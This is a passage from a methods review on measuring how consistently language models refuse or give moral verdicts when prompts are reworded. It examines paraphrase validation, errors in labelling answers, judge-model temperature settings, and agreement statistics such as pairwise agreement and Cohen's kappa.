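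- **Meaning.** A sentence encoder, here a small model called MiniLM-L6-v2, turns each prompt into a list of numbers that a computer can treat as an arrow in space. *Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. The rewording needed a similarity of at least 0.60 to its seed.
- **Wording.** The overlap in characters between the rewording and the seed could be at most 0.90, which removes near-copies.
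- **Apparent risk.** A combined score from three classifiers of toxic, hateful and unsafe text had to lie between 0.30 and 0.70. This gate removes prompts that look plainly dangerous and also those that look plainly innocent.

The final collection has 10,724 prompts, of which at most 2,000 are seeds. At least 8,724 of the 10,000 rewordings therefore passed, so the gates rejected at most 13% of them.

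Nine models answered every prompt once at temperature zero, under a fixed safety instruction meant to imitate a moderated service. For each refused prompt $r$, Anonto and colleagues took the five most similar accepted prompts and gave each pair a confusion score:

$$CS(a,r) = 0.4\,D + 0.1\,S + 0.5\,X$$

$D$ is the average distance between the model's internal representations of matched tokens in the accepted prompt $a$ and the refused prompt $r$. $S$ is the average difference in the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens. $X$ compares the two prompts' *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average over the five pairs is the refused prompt's confusion index. For a whole model, the Confusion Index is the mean of these indices over all refused prompts, the Confusion Rate is the share that are at least 0.75, and the Confusion Depth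 is their standard deviation.

| Model | Prompts refused | Refusal rate | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 6,670 | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% | 0.028 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6,342 | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.9% | 0.029 |
| o3 | 874 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% | 0.030 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 674 | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% | 0.031 |
| Mistral Nemo | 517 | 4.8% | 0.715 | 20.7% | 0.040 |
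| Qwen 3 8B | 500 | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | 499 | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% | 0.038 |
| GPT-4o mini | 409 | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% | 0.033 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 204 | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% | 0.035 |

Anonto and colleagues emphasise that Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refuse almost the same number of prompts but have Confusion Rates of 40.9% and 0.4%. They conclude that a refusal rate does not show how consistently a model refuses. They describe the Llama models as confused nearly everywhere and the Mistral models as confused in particular areas.

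### What the ParaGuard scores measure

All three parts of the confusion score describe the two prompts rather than the answers. The score rises as the prompts become less alike to the model. If a model refused one prompt and accepted another that differed by a single harmless word, the score would be close to zero, even though the answers were clearly inconsistent. Qwen 3's low rate therefore doesn't show that it treats rewordings alike, nor does Llama's high rate show that it contradicts itself.

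The choice of neighbours adds to the problem. Anonto and colleagues define confusion as refusing a prompt while accepting another whose similarity to it is above some threshold, but they compare each refused prompt with the five nearest accepted ones, however distant. Every refusal therefore gets a score, even if the model also refused all the other rewordings of the same seed. Llama 2 13B accepted only 4,054 prompts, so the accepted prompts nearest to those it refused may often be about something else, and that alone could raise its score.

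The big differences in the Confusion Rate come largely from where the cutoff is set. The Confusion Index ranges only from 0.670 to 0.754 across models, and the cutoff of 0.75 is near the top of that range. If each model's scores followed a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation in the table, the rate would be 37% for Mistral 7B and 1% for Qwen 3. For seven of the nine models, the rate predicted this way is within five points of the reported one. The cutoff turns a gap of 0.067 in the average score into a hundredfold gap in the rate. The index also uses each model's own token representations and perplexities, so even the small gap may reflect how the models encode text.

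Among refused prompts that stayed close to their seeds in meaning and wording, Mistral 7B had a Confusion Rate of 59% (19 of 32) for low-risk prompts and 28% (5 of 18) for high-risk ones. Anonto and colleagues infer that refusals near risky wording are more coherent. But the samples are small, and low-risk prompts that shared few characters with their seeds had a rate of 27% (3 of 11), so the pattern may depend on shared wording instead of risk.

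The similarity gate is also loose. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safety check that uses the same cutoff, 0.60, to detect when a rewrite changes an instruction. It caught none of 56 edits that broke the meaning. The lowest similarity among them was 0.832, and changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" in a longer sentence gave 0.96. Frias explains that similarity scores respond strongly to shared words, and a reversal usually changes only one or two words, while an honest paraphrase replaces most of them. Frias tested only a few texts, all from one project, and used a different encoder. However, *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) found that a smaller MiniLM model also scores a sentence as closer to its negation than to a version with a synonym.

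Similarity scores have some value. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), people were more likely to accept a word swap as valid when its score was higher. ParaGuard's rewordings also came from a process designed to preserve intent, so most of them are probably fair. But the gate can't identify the unfair ones, and because keywords were deliberately softened and hardened, an unknown share of the rewordings probably differ from the originals in ways that matter to the decision.

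Given these problems, as well as the phrase-based labels and the single greedy answer per prompt, ParaGuard's scores don't establish how often rewording changes a refusal. Its prompts could be used to measure this. Each prompt is linked to its seed, so a researcher could count how often a model refuses one wording and accepts another from the same seed, then run both again. Anonto and colleagues do not report that flip rate.

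### The ProtectionBench paraphrase check

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) took more care over equivalence in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*. Their test, ProtectionBench, has 285 prompts in which the same event affects a person or animal at little risk and an object at greater risk. In one, steady rain starts falling on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour. The model can move only one under cover at a time and must say which it would deal with first. All nine models sometimes chose the living creature, while four human raters always chose the object. Li and colleagues do not treat either choice as morally correct.

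To check whether the results depended on phrasing, Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite every prompt once. They told it to keep the creature, the object, their physical states, all numbers, both options in their original order, and which side would have to wait, and not to add new hazards, statements about risk, moral rules or third options. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then separately judged each rewrite on four criteria: same meaning, same task constraints, natural English, and a substantial change of wording. Li and colleagues dropped any rewrite that either judge rejected on any criterion and repaired none, which left 262 prompts. They also read 50 of the rewrites themselves and found no change of meaning.

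Four models answered each accepted rewrite four times, and Li and colleagues compared those answers with four existing answers to each original. The table shows how often the models put the creature first.

| Model | Share of answers: original | Share of answers: reworded | Change in points (95% interval) | At least once in four: original | At least once in four: reworded | Change in points (95% interval) |
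|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) | 36.6% | 30.9% | −5.7 (−11.9 to +0.8) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 0.0 (−8.6 to +8.6) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) | 38.6% | 33.2% | −5.3 (−12.9 to +2.5) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) | 84.4% | 81.3% | −3.1 (−19.9 to +12.9) |

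All eight intervals include zero, so the check found no reliable effect of rewording. It rules out an average change of more than about 6 points for DeepSeek, but a fall of 22 points for Jev would still fit the data.

These averages over prompts can hide changes that cancel out. If rewording made a model protect the dog more often in half of the scenes and less often in the other half, the table would look the same. Li and colleagues had the data for a prompt-by-prompt comparison but did not report one. With four answers per wording, the comparison would have been rough, because the models' answers also varied when the wording stayed the same. For example, DeepSeek put the creature first in 15% of its answers to the original prompts, but did so at least once in four tries on 37% of those prompts.

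Two details of the check could have biased it slightly. GLM 5.3 Flash was one of the tested models and also helped select the rewrites, so dropping those it marked as different in meaning could make it look steadier than it is. GPT-5.6 Terra alone labelled the free-text answers to the rewrites, whereas two other models had labelled the original answers and a third had settled their disagreements. A difference between labellers could therefore look like an effect of wording or hide one.

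ProtectionBench's null result covers only neutral rewording of a practical choice, so it does not contradict the evidence that single words can change refusals. For example, the accepted rewrite of the spaniel scene changes "lead the dog" to "guide the dog" and mentions the painting before the dog, without softening or hardening the language.

### How often machine paraphrases fail

People who check ordinary machine paraphrases usually approve nearly all of them. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators judged 328 reworded instructions before anyone had tested a model on them. They disagreed about 39, and after the researchers settled those cases, 319 of the 328 (97.3%) kept the original task. The failures all involved word choice, such as "tine" for "fork". *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit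 Reward Model?* (2025) reports that 39 of 40 paraphrases passed a manual check and that a model flagged 9 of 400 as possibly invalid, though these were paraphrases of chatbot answers rather than prompts.

Questions about values seem harder to reword without changing their meaning. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) used 108 pairs of original and paraphrased questions on social topics and excluded 19 (18%) because the scope or strength had changed. Some paraphrases replaced "citizens" with "everyone", or "should" with "necessary", and the second change could easily reverse a moral verdict. The exclusions came from a fixed list of wordings, so the 18% is not directly comparable to figures based on human ratings.

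Even a 3% failure rate can distort the results, because failed paraphrases are more likely than good ones to flip the model's answer. Suppose 3% of the paraphrases in a test change the meaning. If half of these flip the answer, but only 2% of the good paraphrases do, the failed ones account for 44% of all flips. This share grows as good paraphrases produce fewer flips, so a test with few flips needs better paraphrases.

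Searching for paraphrases that flip a model's answer makes it more likely that they also change the meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two programs that replace words with synonyms until a text classifier changes its answer. People rated whether the edits preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree", and the two programs' edits averaged 3.28 and 2.70. One edit changed the description of a film from "riveting" to "baffling". When Morris and colleagues tightened the limits on meaning and grammar, the rate of successful flips fell from over 80% to under 20%. This drop shows that a measured flip rate can depend heavily on what counts as a paraphrase. It doesn't show that three quarters of the original flips were invalid, because part of the drop must come from giving the program fewer edits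 to try.

### Checking a set of paraphrases

These studies suggest a procedure for validating paraphrases. Before the tested model answers anything, the researcher writes or generates the rewordings, checks them, and fixes the final list. Choosing among them afterwards can make sampling randomness look like paraphrase sensitivity. If a model refuses every wording of a request with probability 0.1, one answer to the original and one to a rewording will differ 18% of the time. With five rewordings, the chance that at least one answer differs from the original's is 47%, so a researcher who reports only the most striking of the five will find apparent sensitivity in almost half of such requests, even though the wording has no effect. Removing rewordings because their answers flipped, on the theory that they must have changed the meaning, biases the estimate of sensitivity downward.

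Human raters then judge each pair without knowing how any model answered. Morris and colleagues advise asking them whether the changes preserve the meaning, because people may call two sentences "similar" when they differ by only a few words, even if those words reverse the message. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gave its raters a list of changes that always count as failures, including a flipped negation, a changed number, a changed modality (such as "must" for "may"), a reversed comparison and an omission that alters the claim. It also told them not to reject a pair merely because the style differs.

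Such questions test for strict equivalence. The automatic check in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also tests whether both questions carry the same assumptions. For refusals, raters should also estimate the asker's purpose. Researchers can show each wording to a different group and ask how likely the sender is to intend harm. Separate groups are useful because people who see both wordings may notice a contrast that nobody would notice in an ordinary conversation. If the two groups give clearly different estimates, the pair is at most strictly equivalent, and the researcher can analyse it separately instead of discarding it.

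Software can help by testing *entailment*, which holds between two statements if the second must be true whenever the first is. The test has to run in both directions, because a one-way test could miss a change of scope. For example, "everyone should be allowed to vote" entails "citizens should be allowed to vote", but the reverse does not hold. Requests are neither true nor false, so they first need rewriting as statements about what the user wants. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) applied a two-way test to sentences that were meant to contradict each other, and kept only pairs with a high contradiction score in both directions. Native speakers then checked samples of both the contradictions and the paraphrases.

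Entailment models cannot replace the raters, however. Frias tried one in place of the similarity gate and measured how often it ranked a faithful rewrite above a broken one. It scored 0.83 on the texts used during development but 0.53 on texts from a separate writing session, where guessing would score 0.5.

The procedure ends with a control edit that does change the meaning. Raters should reject it as a paraphrase, and the tested model's answers should change. If the raters accept it, they are not reading closely. If the model's answers stay the same, finding no effect of paraphrasing is weak evidence that there is none, since the test might be unable to detect any effect. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, report that models' recommendations on medical dilemmas did respond to substantive changes in value-relevant content.

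ProtectionBench has a similar control in ten "Reverse" scenes, where the creature faces the greater danger. In one, a cat falls from a high balcony toward stone while a porcelain cup falls into a padded box. DeepSeek V4 Pro put the creature first in 14% of its answers to the main scenes and in all 40 of its answers to the reversed ones, so the measure responds to a large change in content. A smaller change, such as leaving the painting in the rain for five seconds instead of a minute, would better show how small an effect the paraphrase check could have found.

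## Errors in labelling the answers

A fair paraphrase can still produce a false flip if one of the answers gets the wrong label. Suppose a model declines two differently worded requests for a fake product review. It answers the first with "Sorry, I can't write that" and the second with "I'd rather not, because readers would take it for a real customer's opinion." A phrase matcher that looks for words such as "sorry" or "cannot" counts the first answer as a refusal and the second as compliance.

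A *parser*, a program that extracts a fixed answer from a text, can also fail on formats its author did not expect. A moral test may require "acceptable" or "unacceptable", but the model may write a paragraph that begins "It depends." The parser may then discard the answer or record a default verdict. A badly written parser may match "acceptable" inside "unacceptable" and reverse the verdict.

Judge models handle free text better, but they can label the same text differently on two runs. They also have to label answers that fall between two categories. If two answers explain in general terms how locks work but leave out how to pick one, a judge can label the first a "partial refusal" and the second "compliance" just because the second explanation is slightly longer.

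Some refusals do not appear in the text. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that separate safety classifiers can decline a request. The service then returns a technically successful response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. A labeller that reads only the text may find nothing, or the start of a helpful answer. Developers can also have another model answer declined requests, in which case the label describes the wrong model.

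### Random errors and errors that follow the wording

Suppose a model refuses a request every time, and each label is wrong 3% of the time, independently of the others. Two refusals get different labels if exactly one of the two labels is wrong, which has probability

$$2 \times 0.03 \times 0.97 = 0.058$$

So 5.8% of pairs show a flip even though the model never changed its decision. The chance that the labels disagree when the decision stays the same is 14% with five answers and 46% with twenty. If rewording changes the decision in 2% of pairs, the measured flip rate is 7.6%, and labelling errors account for three quarters of those flips.

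A resampling baseline corrects for errors of this kind, because they occur just as often when the same wording is run twice. In the example, the flip rate would be 5.8% for reruns and 7.6% for rewordings. The difference, 1.8 percentage points, is close to the true 2%.

The baseline doesn't correct for errors that depend on the wording. Suppose one request for the fake review always gets the answer with "Sorry" and the other always gets the polite one. The phrase matcher's labels will then agree across all reruns of each wording and always differ between the two wordings. Strong paraphrase sensitivity would produce the same pattern, and more runs only make the false result look more certain.

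Errors may also affect one label more than the other. If a labeller misses 10% of refusals but never mistakes help for a refusal, 18% of pairs of refusals will show a false flip, but no pairs of helpful answers will. A model that refuses more often would then seem less consistent, even if its decisions never changed.

### How much sensitivity comes from the scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates and greedy decoding. The templates varied the instructions and the answer format, such as whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers, but kept the questions the same.

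They compared two ways of scoring the multiple-choice questions. *Likelihood scoring* takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write one. In the other method, the model wrote an answer and a judge model compared it with the correct one.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge model, the standard deviation was 0.005. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On the MATH benchmark, a parser that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's, so automatic scoring can work if it allows for different ways of writing the same answer.

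Hua and colleagues conclude that the reported sensitivity may come more from rigid scoring than from any weakness in the models, but their human check supports a weaker conclusion. Annotators marked answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma's answers were either all right or all wrong for 86% of the questions, and correctness varied with the template for the other seven. Across the six benchmarks, correctness changed at least once for 27% of questions. These changes largely cancel out in the average accuracy. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports the same pattern in four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on their accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of their answers.

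The fall from 0.28 to 0.005 may not be entirely due to better labelling, either. Likelihood scoring uses the model's probabilities for the option letters, which need not match the written answer that the judge labels.

The study also provides little direct evidence about refusals or moral verdicts. It measured accuracy on questions with known answers, so the judge had an answer key, whereas a judge of refusals has only a written definition to apply. It used greedy decoding, so it did not test sampling randomness. Rewording the questions may also have a larger effect than changing the template. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), rewording lowered accuracy on ARC by 6 to 10 points in two 7-billion-parameter models, although some paraphrases may have lost information the models needed.

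### When the format breaks

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) measured the decision and the format separately. Eight small open models sorted 4,000 news items into World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. They had to return the label and some supporting quotations in JSON, a strict text format that other programs can read. Maiti and Chowdhury wrote the instructions in four ways and ran each version three times at temperature 0.2. They compared labels using a lenient rule that could recover them even from broken JSON.

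| Model | Readable JSON: original instructions | Readable JSON: worst rewording | Same label as original (range over three rewordings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 82.7–93.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 90.8–92.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.6% | 30.9% | 94.1–95.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 96.8% | 95.1% | 95.1–95.7% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 98.4% | 98.5% | 90.1–96.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.2% | 14.1% | 20.4–35.4% |
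| Granite 3.3 8B | 97.3% | 84.7% | 91.0–95.4% |
| LFM2 8B | 97.4% | 96.1% | 92.9–93.7% |

Two of the three rewordings cut the share of Qwen's answers that were readable to about 31%. If "unreadable" counted as a separate label, the first of these rewordings would appear to change about 68% of the answers, but under the lenient rule only 6% have a different or missing label. In one item about golf's Ryder Cup, Qwen chose Sports under both wordings, but after the rewording it left out the brackets around a list of phrases, which made the JSON invalid. Sampling does not explain the drop, because 98% of the items got readable JSON in all three runs of the original instructions.

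Olmo's labels seem to change much more, possibly because many of them are missing. Across reruns of the original instructions, 34.0% of its items kept the same label and 34.7% had readable JSON every time. The two figures are similarly close for all eight models, which suggests that the rerun comparison counted unreadable answers as changed labels. If the lenient rule also failed to find a label in many of Olmo's answers, missing labels would also explain Olmo's low agreement under rewording.

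Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, found a similar breakdown at temperature zero. They gave five compact models 150 queries, each with five rewordings. Some queries asked for only a label or a single choice, but rewording could make the models answer in conversational prose, which exact-match scoring misjudged. Maiti and Chowdhury found that the decision usually stayed the same, but Liu and Meng did not. Only about 22% of the answers to reworded versions of these queries contained the correct label anywhere. The true share of correct decisions could be higher, since the search looked for whole words and would miss a correct answer phrased differently. Even so, the result gives no reason to assume that only the format changed.

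Counting unreadable answers separately helps to distinguish the two problems. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) did this for models that classify images after seeing worked examples. As the number of examples grew, one model's accuracy halved while every output remained a valid label, so its choices had become worse. In two other models, 90% to 98% of outputs were no longer valid labels.

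Discarding unreadable outputs is risky because they tend to cluster. A judge's outputs can also be unreadable. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short answers to 15 science questions. The parser failed on 30 of the judge's outputs, all from three questions, and it failed on every answer to two of them. If one wording of a request causes most of the failures, discarding them limits the comparison to requests where that wording produced readable outputs.

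### Judge models and the temperature setting

*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined the judge model in aisev, an open-source safety-testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program did not set a temperature for its judge, so the judge ran at the provider's default of 1.0. Verdicts on answers near the line between pass and fail then changed between identical runs. For some answers, the disagreement reached about 50% over 20 runs, the rate expected from a coin toss.

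Setting the temperature to 0 reduced these flips but didn't eliminate them. Across 690 calls to models from two providers, one or two of seven borderline answers still got different verdicts on different runs, even when the settings allowed the judge to pick only its most probable token. Seven borderline answers can't show how often an ordinary label changes, but borderline answers matter most in a search for flips.

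This kind of noise can average out. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of an answer's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. Yet the mean scores ranked the answers equally well at all three temperatures, correlating at about 0.88 with the intended order. A judge this noisy may be good enough to compare groups of answers but not to decide whether two particular answers differ.

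Researchers can no longer set the temperature of many newer models. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets a temperature other than the default, and Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can also return an error. An error message in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that GPT-5 nano accepts only a temperature of 1. Braintrust, which makes prompt-management software, advises customers to set a temperature for GPT-5.1 and later models only when reasoning is off, and never for older GPT-5 models. In *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, Google strongly recommends keeping Gemini 3 Pro at its default temperature of 1.0.

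OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores any temperature set for Claude Opus 4.7 and returns a normal response. With no error message to alert them, researchers who set the temperature to zero there may publish a setting that was never applied.

One alternative is to run an open judge model on batch-invariant software. Another is to label each answer several times and take the majority. If each label is wrong 3% of the time independently, a majority of three is wrong only 0.26% of the time, and the false flip rate for two refusals falls from 5.8% to 0.5%. Taking the majority does not help with an answer that the judge labels each way half the time, because the majority is as random as a single label. These answers need a person's judgment or a label of their own, such as "unclear".

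### Why a repeatable judge can still be wrong

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models that read two answers and choose the better one. On one benchmark, Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself almost perfectly across reruns, scoring 0.992 where 1 is complete agreement. But it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, although each pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and chose one position about 62% of the time. Agreement across reruns does not rule out this bias, since a judge that always chose the first answer would get a perfect score.

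A judge of refusals can have a similar bias. If it labels every apology as a refusal, and one wording of a request draws more apologies than another, it will report a difference in refusals no matter how many times the researcher reruns the judge.

Such errors can be uneven, as they were for Zhu's judge. It checked whether each answer contained ten specific points, and Zhu knew the correct verdicts because the answers were built from those points. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of its verdicts. It accepted 10.4% of the absent points but rejected only 0.1% of those present, and five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Zhu points out that repeatedly sampling one judge with one set of instructions measures only the randomness of its decoding. Learning about the judge itself requires correct labels or several versions of the instructions.

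Rewording the instructions given to a labelling model can change many of its labels. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a language model to label whether job tasks are exposed to automation. Each of three rewordings of the instructions changed 11% to 16% of the yes-or-no labels, although the task descriptions stayed the same. Some of these labels might also have changed if the model had been rerun with the original instructions. The comparison does not show which version of the instructions gave the right labels.

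### Checking the labels

A researcher can test a judge before using it. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) screened candidate judges first for output in the required format, then for correct verdicts, and then for reliability, keeping only those that passed each stage.

Relabelling identical texts measures the random part of the error. The researcher sends a sample of answers through the judge twice, with response caching switched off so that the service does not simply return the stored verdict. If a share $d$ of the labels differ between the two passes, and the measured flip rate between wordings is $m$, then the estimated rate of real flips is

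$$f = \frac{m-d}{1-2d}$$

If $m$ is 12% and $d$ is 5.8%, $f$ is 7.0%. The formula assumes two labels and independent errors that are equally common for every answer, so it is only a rough guide for borderline answers. It also does not account for a mistake that the judge makes both times. When two answers match exactly, the researcher can give them the same label.

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes, so the judges should preferably come from different developers. A person can then label the answers on which the judges disagree. Discarding those answers instead, as in Larsen's stricter analysis, also removes answers that really are borderline. Agreement between judges does not prove that a label is right, as the automatic panel in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* showed.

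Human labels are the best check for errors that depend on the wording. The raters should not know which wording produced an answer, and the researcher should calculate the judge's error rates separately for each wording. If the judge misses 2% of refusals under one wording and 10% under the other, a model that always refuses will appear to refuse eight percentage points less often under the second. With 100 refusals per wording, the 10% estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a much smaller sample could easily miss the difference.

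The raters should read some pairs with matching labels as well as the apparent flips. Kadadekar checked flips by hand and found that most were false, but checking only apparent flips can't find real ones that the labels missed. Showing the judge the same version of the request with every answer also helps, because then a harsher wording can't influence the label directly.

Partial refusals need a different remedy, because careful people can disagree about how to label them. The researcher can report the flip rate twice, counting partial refusals once as refusals and once as compliance. A request that flips under both treatments must have received at least one full refusal and one full answer. The share of such requests is the sum of the two flip rates minus the flip rate with all three labels. In Larsen's pooled results, only about 4% of requests received both a full refusal and a full answer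 in twenty runs.

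## Agreement statistics and comparison of answer distributions

After labeling the answers, the researcher must choose a measure of consistency, and different measures can give very different numbers for the same answers. Suppose a model refuses a request in four of five runs. The share of answers with the most common label is 0.8, but the share of pairs that agree is only 0.6 (six of ten), and the score is 0 if any flip makes the request inconsistent.

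### Agreement between repeated answers

*Pairwise agreement* is the share of pairs of answers that have the same label. If $r$ of $n$ answers are refusals and the rest comply, it is

$$A = \frac{r(r-1) + (n-r)(n-r-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of runs that give the same answer. Its expected value is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of refusal. This doesn't depend on the number of runs, so studies with few runs can be compared fairly with studies that have many. The main fault of pairwise agreement is that it is high for any model that mostly gives one answer. A model that refuses everything scores 1, and a model that refuses every request with probability 0.95 scores 0.905, although chance alone decides which requests it answers.

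The *share of prompts with any flip* does depend on the number of runs. At $p = 0.95$, a twenty-run study would find flips in almost seven times as many prompts as a two-run study of the same model. Readers can correct for this if the researcher publishes the answer counts for each prompt. When one answer in twenty differs from the rest, a random sample of five includes it 25% of the time and a random pair 10%. Averaging these chances over all prompts gives the flip rate that a five-run or two-run study would probably have found.

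Some studies report how often a model gives a particular verdict at least once, which doesn't distinguish inconsistency from a steady preference for that verdict. In the test by Li and colleagues, a model chooses between a creature at little risk and an object at greater risk. MiniMax M3 and Jev 1.13 both chose the creature at least once in four tries on 84.6% of the prompts. But MiniMax varied its choice across the four tries on 75% of the prompts, while Jev did so on 10% and chose the creature all four times on about 75%.

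If a model were equally likely to choose the creature on every prompt, we could use its average rate to predict the share of prompts on which it would do so at least once in four tries. MiniMax chose the creature in 44% of its answers, which gives a prediction of 90%, close to the actual 85%. GPT-5.6 Sol chose it in 31% of its answers, which gives a prediction of 77%, but the actual figure was 35%. Sol's choices therefore depended mostly on the scene, while MiniMax's were closer to random on each prompt.

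Ahn and Yin divide the number of distinct answers among five responses by five. They apply this score both to five reruns of a prompt and to five paraphrases, so the two results are on the same scale. But the score is 0.4 whether the answers split four to one or three to two, and perfect consistency gives 0.2 instead of 0.

*Modal agreement* is the share of answers that have the most common label:

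$$M = \frac{\max_k n_k}{n}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of answers with label $k$. Larsen's stability index is this measure over twenty runs. Small samples make it too high, because one label usually leads by chance. At $p = 0.5$, five runs split 5–0 with probability 2/32, 4–1 with probability 10/32 and 3–2 with probability 20/32. The expected value is

$$\frac{2}{32}(1) + \frac{10}{32}(0.8) + \frac{20}{32}(0.6) = 0.69$$

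When agreement is measured as the share of runs that give the most common answer, a model that picks between two answers with equal probability scores 0.69 on average over four or five runs. This average approaches 0.5 as the number of runs grows. A score of 0.69 from so few runs therefore does not show that a model is moderately stable.

High agreement also does not mean that the answers are right. Flouro and Chadwick asked a small Qwen model ten paraphrases of a question about the largest planet. Its answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and its modal agreement was 0.2. After they compressed the model, six of the ten answers named the sun, which raised agreement to 0.6.

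*Entropy* measures how evenly the answers are spread over the labels. Dividing it by its maximum puts it on a scale from 0, when all the answers match, to 1, when every label is equally common:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_k \hat p_k \log \hat p_k}{\log K}$$

Normalized entropy, $-\sum_k \hat p_k \log \hat p_k / \log K$, measures how evenly answers are spread across labels, where $\hat p_k$ is the observed share of label $k$ and $K$ is the number of labels. Small samples bias the estimate downward. The result also depends on how many labels the researcher allows. An even split between refusal and compliance scores 1 with two labels, but 0.63 if "partial refusal" is also available and no answer receives it.

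The table shows the expected value of each measure for a request with $p = 0.5$.

| Measure | 2 runs | 5 runs | 20 runs | Endless runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any flip | 50% | 94% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Modal agreement | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

### Correcting for chance agreement

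Two runs of a model that refuses nearly everything will mostly agree, even if its few exceptions are random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed share of prompts on which the two runs agree. $P_e$ is the expected share if each run's overall refusal rate stayed the same but its refusals were distributed randomly across the prompts.

Suppose two runs agree on 94 of 100 prompts. If each run refuses 95 of the 100, the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, and kappa is only 0.37. If each run refuses 50, $P_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.88, although the raw agreement is the same.

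Kappa therefore depends heavily on the choice of prompts. If the researcher takes the first test and adds 100 plainly harmless questions that both runs answer, kappa rises from 0.37 to 0.94, although the model behaves exactly as before. For two runs at the same settings, the expected kappa over a large set of prompts is about

$$\kappa \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{\bar p\,(1 - \bar p)}$$

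where $p_i$ is the refusal probability of prompt $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average. It is high when the prompts differ a lot in how likely the model is to refuse them. If every prompt has $p = 0.95$, kappa is about zero despite 90.5% agreement. If both runs refuse everything, kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

A researcher can avoid most of this problem by comparing two kappas on the same prompts, one between two runs of the original wording and one between the original and the rewording. However, a general shift in the refusal rate also lowers kappa. If the model refuses 95 of 100 prompts in the original wording and 85 in the rewording, kappa cannot exceed 0.46, even if the model also refused all 85 under the original wording.

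*Fleiss' kappa* handles more than two answers per prompt. It uses the same formula, but $P_o$ is the average pairwise agreement within prompts, and $P_e$ is the sum of the squared shares of each label in the whole data set. It ignores which run or wording produced a label, so if a study runs five wordings once each, the value can be the same whether one wording causes many refusals or the model refuses at random.

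*Krippendorff's alpha* compares observed with expected disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

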